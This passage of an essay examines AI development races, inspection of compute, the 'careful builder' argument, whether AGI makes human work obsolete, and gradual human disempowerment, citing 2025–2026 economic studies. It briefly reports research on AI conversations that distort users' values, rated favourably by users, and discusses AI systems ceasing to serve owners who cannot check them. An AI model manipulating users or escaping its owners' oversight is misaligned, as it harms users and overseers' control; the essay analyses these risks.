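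Inspections give each side a reason to trust the other, and they can also take away the reward for cheating. In the original game, a lone winner gets 4. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the honest country starts racing too, and the cheat gets 1. If they do so with probability *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back, whenever *d* is above one third. Inspectors who miss many violations could therefore still remove the temptation to cheat, though the honest country bears the loss each time they fail.

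In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. The companies race if this risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, while at levels in between either outcome is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

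Their model also suggests how much risk a company might accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies race, and that safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. The formula implies that two evenly matched companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together unless the risk of disaster is above about 10 percent a year. The companies in the model care only about losing their own profits. They would slow down at a lower level of risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

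Real competitors are rarely evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the leading country pauses while the one behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players in a simplified race. In each round of the game, cutting corners earns more points than being careful. Over the whole race, two players who always cut corners score 68 points before accounting for disaster, while two careful players score 59. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent, cutting corners therefore leaves both players worse off on average.

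Inspectors would have some advantages with AI. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which satellites can see. Aguirre notes that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips. He suggests that timing a chip's reply to a coded message could verify its location, since no signal travels faster than light.

But computing power may not remain a good measure of capability. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to recognise images equally well fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it would fall almost a hundredfold in five years, and a legal limit would have to fall with it. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That looks doubtful now that companies sell their most general models to the public and use similar models to develop new ones.

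### The careful builder

The inevitability argument was there at OpenAI's beginning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In March 2023 Musk signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That July he announced a new AI company, xAI, and said that he would pause if he could but that a pause wasn't realistic.

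Anthropic gives a similar reason in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Anthropic wrote this almost five years after its founding, so it is better evidence of how the company justifies itself now than of why its founders left OpenAI.

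The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. How it turns out depends partly on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Our joining in won't make the others much more reckless.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a related worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies and leaves the field to reckless ones. The second premise is plausible. Nearly every founder believes the third, and outsiders can only partly check it by looking at what the companies publish and how they behave.

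The fourth premise is easy to overlook. In another example with invented numbers, reckless companies would build AGI with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a careful company would build it with a 10 percent chance. If the careful company joins the race and has a one in four chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20 to 17.5 percent. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises each company's risk by more than a seventh, joining makes disaster more likely than staying out.

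The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google and DeepMind, former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and all of them now compete for the same customers. OpenAI recognised the problem in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A company that sincerely held the careful-builder argument would make such a promise, though it would be costly to keep once investors expected a return.

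### Technologies that people held back

People who rely on the first premise often shift between two meanings of "inevitable". AGI could be inevitable within the next few centuries but not within the next few years, and delay would be pointless only if it were inevitable within a few years. The belief that AGI is inevitable can also help make it so, if each company builds AGI because it assumes the others will. Executives who called for a slowdown in 2026 evidently thought that people could affect the pace.

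Human cloning shows that people can leave a technology unused. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but no one is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, so law can't be the whole explanation. Aguirre cites cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which armies could probably have tried to create but chose not to.

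Cloning was easy to give up, however. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the idea of trying this with babies horrifies most people. A cloned soldier would take 18 years to grow up and would fight no better than the original. AI companies, in contrast, can sell each improvement on the way to AGI, and there is no obvious point where they should stop. AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because a frontier data centre is harder to hide than a cloning clinic, which could fit in an ordinary building.

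Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they give their owners real power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Treaties, pressure and American protection kept many capable countries from building nuclear weapons, so their spread was not inevitable. But the great powers kept their own. Aguirre acknowledges that the record of stopping major powers from developing something they badly want isn't good. His proposal therefore depends on persuading American and Chinese leaders that they wouldn't control superintelligence if they had it.

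## The argument that human work becomes obsolete

Whichever company or country wins the race to AGI, it will own machines that can do other people's jobs. Many people conclude that human work would then become obsolete, meaning that nobody would need it any more. In economic terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines will be able to do every task that employers now pay people to do.
2. They will do it more cheaply.
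3. Their owners will be able to make as many of them as they want.
4. So nobody's wage can stay above the cost of a machine that does the same work.

The conclusion is about wages, so it could come true even if everybody had a job. Work would become fully obsolete only if the machine cost less than a person needs to live on.

### Workers and horses

In 1821 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour. Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, gave the argument its best-known form in 1983. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

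The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

The usual objection to comparing workers with horses is that people can change jobs, whereas horses had only their muscles to offer. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent are now, but the rest found other work. This objection holds for machines like tractors, which replace physical labor, but AGI by definition could learn the new mental jobs too, perhaps before people did. The horse comparison is therefore only as strong as the premise that machines will be able to do everything. It also leaves out that people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines.

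### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent hour

The standard reason for thinking that people will always have work also comes from Ricardo. His principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can gain by dividing up the work even if one of them is better at everything.

| | Letters per hour | Accounts checked per hour | Letters given up to check one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
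| Anna | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The machine is 50 times as fast as Anna at letters and 10 times as fast at accounts. In a ten-hour day, the company needs ten accounts checked and as many letters written as possible. The machine alone could check the accounts in an hour and write 900 letters in the other nine. If Anna checks the accounts, the machine can write 1,000 letters. The company gains from employing her, although the machine is faster at both tasks.

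Each hour of Anna's work saves a tenth of an hour of machine time. If the machines rent for $300 an hour, her hour is worth up to $30 to an employer. If factories build so many machines that the rent falls to $5, no employer will pay her more than 50 cents an hour, or $20 for a 40-hour week, even though she still has a comparative advantage in checking accounts.

Comparative advantage therefore protects her employment but not her wage. She may still end up without work if she can't live on 50 cents, or if a minimum wage makes it illegal to hire her for that.

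### Restrepo's model

Whether 50 cents is a disaster depends on what it buys, because the same machines would make many goods cheaper. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works this out for a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist whose work with Acemoglu on ageing and robots was discussed earlier, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the simplest version of the argument, adding people and machines together as a single input to production. The Industrial Revolution eventually raised the average return to labour to about 20 times what people need to survive, because labour was the scarce input. Once machines can substitute perfectly for people, labour is no longer scarce.

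Restrepo looks at each kind of work separately. The amount that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the amount people do, *Q* is the computing power (or "compute") that machines spend on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. He makes two main assumptions. The first is that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms. The other is that total compute keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, where workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output.

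He then separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

In the model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If, for example, only people repaired power stations while machines did everything else, the machines' output would grow every year but the number of repairers would not. Repairs would then hold back the whole economy until it was worth using compute for them too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only at wages too low to make automating it worthwhile.

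In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *H* is all human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. The table uses invented numbers, with *H* at 100 and *A* at 1.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
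| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, even as labour's share of income heads towards zero. If total wages were lower, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce and earn what they did before. On this view, Anna's 50 cents would have to buy about as much as her old wage did, unless other workers had gained what she lost. The argument applies to workers as a group, so a translator could still lose most of her income.

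The guarantee also depends on compute and labour being the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. People in the zone would need land and energy, and the owners of data centres might outbid them for both. Horses lost land in a similar way. About a quarter of American cropland once grew their feed, but farmers found better uses for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these resources as well as their labour, though the second point offers little help to people who rent their homes and own no land.

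Society as a whole gets richer in the model, so sharing the gains would be cheap. In the last row of the table, a 2 percent tax on income from compute would nearly triple what workers receive. Restrepo suggests providing a universal income or treating compute as a public resource like land.

His figures also suggest roughly how far away this world is. He puts the capacity of all today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Together, the brains of the world's 8 billion people would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of its computers. If AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much compute as a brain, labour could still earn nearly all income. With compute doubling every year, computers would match the total capacity of human brains in 16 to 23 years. But a pocket calculator beats a brain at arithmetic with a tiny fraction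 of its capacity, so machines may need far less compute than a brain for many jobs.

Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, companies automate work gradually and total wages rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and the limit is software, each advance can affect an occupation suddenly. The last people whose skills machines can't copy may earn very high wages for a while, because everyone needs them, then lose that premium as soon as software can do their work.

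### Work that people might keep

The premise that machines will do every task is the easiest to doubt. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its title from Hans Moravec's observation that some things people do easily, such as walking and picking things up, are hard for machines. The paper assumes that machines can never do one essential physical task, and that physical work as a whole always earns a fixed share of income. If that share is 20 percent, wages stay at 20 percent of income however much compute there is, so they grow with the economy. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on machines never being able to do that task. Robots still fumble many simple tasks, but they have been improving quickly.

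*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts instead that people will remain essential for checking what machines do. AI agents can produce work faster than anyone can verify it, and unchecked work may look useful while doing hidden damage. People would therefore move into setting goals, checking results and taking responsibility for mistakes. This describes many offices in 2026 quite well, but it is less convincing as a forecast about AGI. In mathematics, programs already check proofs that are millions of lines long. Checking a business plan is much harder, but if no machine ever learns to do it, the argument that human work becomes obsolete fails, because its first premise is that machines can do every task.

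Some tasks are valuable because a person does them. A phone can beat the world chess champion, but people still pay to watch the champion play. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch". He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI understood you perfectly, or keep a sick child from the best diagnosis because a machine had made it. Most people probably wouldn't deny the child that diagnosis. But at a concert or a funeral, the audience or the family may want a human being there, and more compute can't make a machine human.

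If such wants last, they could support a lot of income. Workers now receive a little over half of world output. Suppose the economy grew tenfold and people spent only 5 percent of their income on work they wanted a human to do. That spending would equal half of today's output, so total pay would hardly change even though labour's share of income would fall from over half to 5 percent. It is less clear whether everyone could earn a living this way. In professional chess, for example, a few famous players earn most of the money.

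### Cost, delay and law

Machines may be able to do a job and still cost too much. In 2025, one of Nvidia's H100 chips rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. If one chip could do an office worker's job at her speed, that price would cap her wage. If the job took a hundred chips, the cap would be $200 to $400 an hour and would hardly affect her. Nobody knows how many chips AGI would need, but the autumn's results in mathematics give a hint about the cost. A full solution to an open problem cost at most about as much as a professor earns in a month or two, and professors had not found one.

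Energy matters more as a limit on the number of machines than as a running cost. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 7 cents an hour, a small part of the price of renting one. But a data centre can't run without a grid connection. A long shortage of chips or power would keep the price of compute high, which would also keep the wage ceiling high. Restrepo suggests that people might also save compute for more important problems, such as fusion power or defence against asteroids, and not automate much of today's work.

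Employers can be slow to adopt a machine even when it is cheap. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Genre and Parpais (2026) report the results of a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Early that year, 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, but only 31 percent of the users had seen productivity gains. Thirty-eight percent of firms said the main obstacle to using it more was that they had no use for it. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Delay doesn't change where wages end up, but it can matter a great deal to a worker of 55, who may retire before they get there.

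A law can protect a job by banning whatever would replace the worker. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so its filling stations still employ attendants. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, although therapists there may use AI for paperwork. Such laws remove the ceiling that the alternative puts on wages, and customers pay higher prices as a result. They work best for services that people have to buy locally, and can't do much for a translator if publishers are free to have the book translated abroad.

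### Employment in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of AI's effect on jobs so far. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how much of each job language models could take on, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

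Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

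Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them or cutting their base pay. The obsolescence argument predicts lower wages, but employers rarely like to cut pay, so the first sign of competition from machines may well be fewer advertised jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task for the user. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where it mostly helped the user, especially among experienced workers, as the distinction between automation and augmentation would suggest.

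They don't claim that AI caused the decline. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so a weak job market for graduates could produce a similar pattern. When the team allowed for education, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9, and chance became a more plausible explanation. Trends in the two groups had also differed during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. But the gap has kept widening, and there is also a gap among similar young workers in jobs that don't require a degree.

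Government records point in the same direction. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found in US Census Bureau data that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent over ten quarters. Changes in interest rates may have caused up to a quarter of the relative decline.

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts in France. It combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with the bank's survey of firms, and used a language model to rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in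 the least exposed.

Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, which makes that result less bad than it sounds beside the American one. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the number of young people's permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. If a firm hires three people instead of four because one fewer has left, its staff stays the same size. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. People who already have a job are fairly comfortable in such a market, but it is hard to find a first one.

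The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. In November 2026, Statistics Canada again found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics added that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

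Bank of Canada researchers compared how often workers with the highest and lowest exposure to AI found jobs, according to the business news site The Logic. The gap widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, but the two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. This doesn't necessarily contradict Statistics Canada, because total employment can keep growing while it becomes harder to enter an occupation.

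Across the three countries, the clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs is fewer openings for people starting out, though the size of the drop is uncertain. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

Even perfect figures for 2026 would be weak evidence about AGI, because they describe machines that do only some of the tasks in a job. Similar figures for horses would have been misleading. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but people still needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. An economist studying horse employment in 1900 would have found no sign of obsolescence, but the number of horses fell once engines could do the rest of their work too.

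The figures also can't show that human workers are becoming obsolete, as horses did. We would expect junior hiring to drop if AGI were on its way, but also if AI were about to level off as a useful office tool that does what trainees used to do. The evidence for the obsolescence argument would be much stronger if experienced workers' pay began to follow the price of compute in occupations where AI could do the whole job.

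### Mathematicians and forecasters

AI has advanced so far in mathematics that the field's early-career researchers are worth watching. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released its results on hundreds of open problems, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

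The survey measures expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also doesn't show that the jobs will disappear. Universities pay mathematicians to teach as well as do research, and a department may want people who understand a proof even if none of them could have found it. But people who expect to have no career may leave before any employer replaces them, and a field can lose a generation of researchers that way.

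In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The dates are late partly because the question is strict, since a single occupation in which AI didn't yet outperform people would delay the answer. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn, which arrived much sooner than other skilled forecasters had expected. Even with an accurate date, we wouldn't know when wages will fall, because the question leaves out nurses, plumbers and others whose work is mainly physical. It also leaves out the cost of the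 machines, and AI could outperform nearly every lawyer in 2047 but still be more expensive than hiring one.

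## Whether people would also lose influence, purpose and their place

Some writers think machines that took people's jobs would also make them obsolete as voters, in their families and in their free time. Governments might stop caring what people want, people might find nothing left that seems worth doing, and machines might eventually take humanity's place. These fears rest on different arguments, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. A universal income, for instance, would replace lost salaries, but a government that no longer needed its people could later take it away.

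### Why governments and companies might stop serving people

Most accounts of people losing control to AI involve a machine that turns on its makers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control slowly, even if no AI system ever plots against them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well.
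2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work and thought.
3. Organisations that replace people with AI will have less reason to serve them.
4. Competition pushes organisations to replace people, because those that don't will be slower and more expensive.
5. The damage spreads. A company that grows rich without employees can spend its money on lobbying, for example, and on changing public opinion.
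6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and in the worst case could die out.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. In a typical rich country, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $400,000 in tax from her wages. Her parents and the finance ministry both have a reason to want her school to be good. If machines do the work she would have done, the government still spends the $150,000 but collects no tax on her wages, so only her parents have a reason to want a good school.

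Governments also need people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow seized power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. With drones that obeyed every order, the plotters wouldn't have needed those officers.

But governments do look after people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend around 8 percent of national income on public pensions for retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that votes can protect people without jobs, at least while most voters still have jobs. Workers may support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves, and the owner of a data centre might not feel the same way about people who have never worked.

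Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if people's share of wealth and decisions shrinks, even if they live better than before, and absolute if they can no longer get what they need. The British aristocracy lost influence in the relative sense. Dukes no longer run the country, but they live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. They benefited from the fact that a country run for ordinary people has to provide food, clean air and medicine, which dukes need too, whereas an economy of machines could function without any of these.

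People already hand some decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might distort a person's view of reality, replace their values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people talked about relationships. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly, so a company that trains its models on ratings has an incentive to produce more of them. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they mostly couldn't tell what people did afterwards.

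*Who's in Charge?* uses competition to connect these conversations to the larger argument. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent machines. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still approves it.

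### What oil states suggest

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, but some governments already get much of their money from resource rents, usually from oil, instead of from taxes on work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning of what governments might do once they no longer depend on their citizens.

People in resource-rich autocracies have fared very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s and then spent decades under one autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

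Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers become generous when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Oman's rulers faced such a movement in the 1960s and 1970s, and built schools and clinics to draw support away from it. In a comparison of many countries, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Separatist revolts had no such effect, perhaps because schools and clinics don't satisfy people who want their own country.

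Oman's rulers shared oil money because they were afraid of losing power. A government with automated police and soldiers might have little to fear, and so less reason to share the wealth from AI. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, since cutting them gives opponents a cause, but a ruler who no longer worries about opponents could cut them anyway.

Oil also helps autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and reported that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The effect on existing democracies is much less clear, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable and others finding no effect.

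Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that a general rule holds even for autocracies. They find the pattern almost entirely in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and it disappears when they correct for survivorship bias, the error of counting only the cases that lasted. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark are stable democracies, and that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

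A government that does not need its citizens' taxes does not always neglect them. A country with working courts, a free press and fair elections seems to have a good chance of sharing the money, which is a reason to strengthen those institutions before AI brings in much revenue. Norway is only partly reassuring, because its government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and so still depends heavily on people who work. Every oil state, even Equatorial Guinea, has also needed some human labour, such as soldiers.

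Another, more hopeful difference between oil and AI is that competition may keep AI too cheap for its makers to dominate anyone, while an oilfield keeps most of its value whatever other producers do. But even if AI is cheap, the government could still tax land, energy or other companies' profits instead of wages, so cheap AI wouldn't restore the government's need for workers.

### Votes, shares and the law

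Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one problem makes another worse, but none in which people notice and push back. He compares the situation to a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who expect to lose their influence may likewise act long before they lose it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because it could arrive before any technological one.

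Some people have already noticed and are pushing back. A poll that circulated in the summer of 2026 suggested that Americans had become more hostile to building data centres than to building nuclear power plants. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so people will have less power to resist later, when employers need them less. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

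Another reason for doubt is that companies belong to shareholders, who don't want to lose their money and can replace the directors. They don't need to understand every decision an AI system makes, just as savers don't follow every trade their pension fund makes. They could also ask AI systems to warn them if they were losing control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the possibility that advanced AI may help people deal with the problem among the reasons for not worrying.

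The usual answer is that cautious companies lose to less cautious competitors. If one shipping company lets an AI system set prices and routes within seconds, while another waits for its directors to understand and approve each change, the first wins the customers. Its directors also know less every year about the business they are supposed to control. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI, after which the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

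Much then depends on whether the AI system keeps serving its owners when they can't check its work. If it does, they can still spend the profits, and it is hard to see how they would all lose power at once. If it doesn't, people haven't solved the ordinary problem of making AI do what they want, and the danger is less separate from that problem than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Ownership wouldn't protect most people in either case, since the richest tenth of American households hold almost 90 percent of the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1 percent.

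Legal scholars have proposed using company law to keep AI's earnings in human hands. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests placing AI agents inside registered companies, called A-corps, that the AI would run and people would own. Courts would then know whom to hold responsible when an agent causes harm. Critics might object that this invites machines to take over the economy, but the paper argues that the returns from automating labour will go somewhere with or without A-corps. It adds that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

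The law protects weak people against strong ones, which is why old people can live safely in houses full of valuables. This protection is less reliable when lawmakers want the property themselves. Between about 1750 and 1850, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that enclosed common land, and most of the villagers who had grazed animals there had no vote. Ownership and legal rights are therefore safest when the people who hold them can also vote out the government.

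In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the claim that AI will gain power from the claim that people will lose it, and holds that the second needs its own support. Bales also notes that it matters which people lose control, because a cruel dictator's loss differs from a democracy's. A machine that cures a disease, for example, exercises power but also gives patients more power over their own lives. The conflict is sharper when people and machines need the same land or electricity.

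Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates to represent ordinary people. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Human oversight slows decisions, so a country that requires it may fall behind one that doesn't, as in the race between states.

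### Shame in front of machines

People could keep their votes and savings and still feel that machines had left them without a purpose. The philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Nazi Germany, wrote about a similar feeling. In 1942 he visited an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend he calls T. When the machines began to run, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his clumsy body.

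In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), Anders called T.'s shame that nobody had designed him "Promethean shame", after the Titan who brought fire to humanity. He thought people used to be proud of what they made, but now compared themselves with their products and felt inferior. Engineers can improve a machine every year, while the human body stays much the same.

Anders drew a broad conclusion from one man's behaviour at an exhibition, and T. might just have been bored. Hardly anyone feels ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can. Such shame is more plausible when a machine surpasses people at a skill they have built their lives around. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

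A machine that beats everyone can spoil the game for a champion but still help other players improve. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players over seven decades. They found that players made better decisions and tried more new moves after machines overtook them.

### Whether cures make up for lost purpose

People who build AI usually respond to fears about the future by pointing to AI's benefits, especially in medicine. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, thinks this misunderstands what people are afraid of. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 percent said they worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. A job provides income, status, company and some control over one's life. When pollsters ask Americans to choose between well-paid jobs and direct income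 support as the response to AI, most choose jobs.

Teslo, who has a background in biology, calls curing disease a noble mission, but she writes that a vague promise of cures would not be worth a "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence". She suspects that AI leaders keep bringing up cancer because we still know how to talk about health and comfort, whereas the weakening of religion and civic life has left us much less sure how to talk about dignity or what makes a life worthwhile.

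Teslo is right that a cure doesn't address the fear of being useless. Her claim that the cure wouldn't be worth the loss is harder to defend, because the gains and losses fall on different people. A 40-year-old woman with cancer may reasonably want the drug even if it means her neighbour has nothing to do. Teslo leaves open whether anyone will have to choose between the two. The polls are also difficult to interpret. People may prefer a job to a government payment because they like working, or because they don't trust the government to keep paying, in which case they are worried about influence as well as purpose.

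Research on unemployment gives some idea of what people lose. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed only about half as many library books. The researchers timed people in the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women, who still had households to run.

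The villagers were also poor and lived among people who thought a man ought to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found a way to separate these effects. In 2014 they reported that long-term unemployed Germans became clearly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else about their circumstances changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation, it might fade in a society where no one had to work.

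### A life without necessary work

The Irish philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that many jobs are bad for the people who do them, and that we should want machines to take them over. He is more concerned that people could no longer find meaning in helping to make discoveries and solve big problems if machines did all of this work.

His answer is a life built around play and projects that people choose for themselves. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer doesn't want to walk to the hole and drop the ball in, or to have a machine do it for her. People can still develop skill, judgement and friendship in games even when machines play better.

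In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers an even harder case, in which technology is so advanced that leisure might seem pointless too. You might stop exercising if a pill kept you fit, and give up gardening if a robot grew better roses. Bostrom thinks some purposes would remain because they require a particular person. If your friend wants you to write the wedding speech yourself, a better speech from a machine won't do. A family may want to keep up its own traditions, and a small child may want her own father to read to her even though a machine has a better voice.

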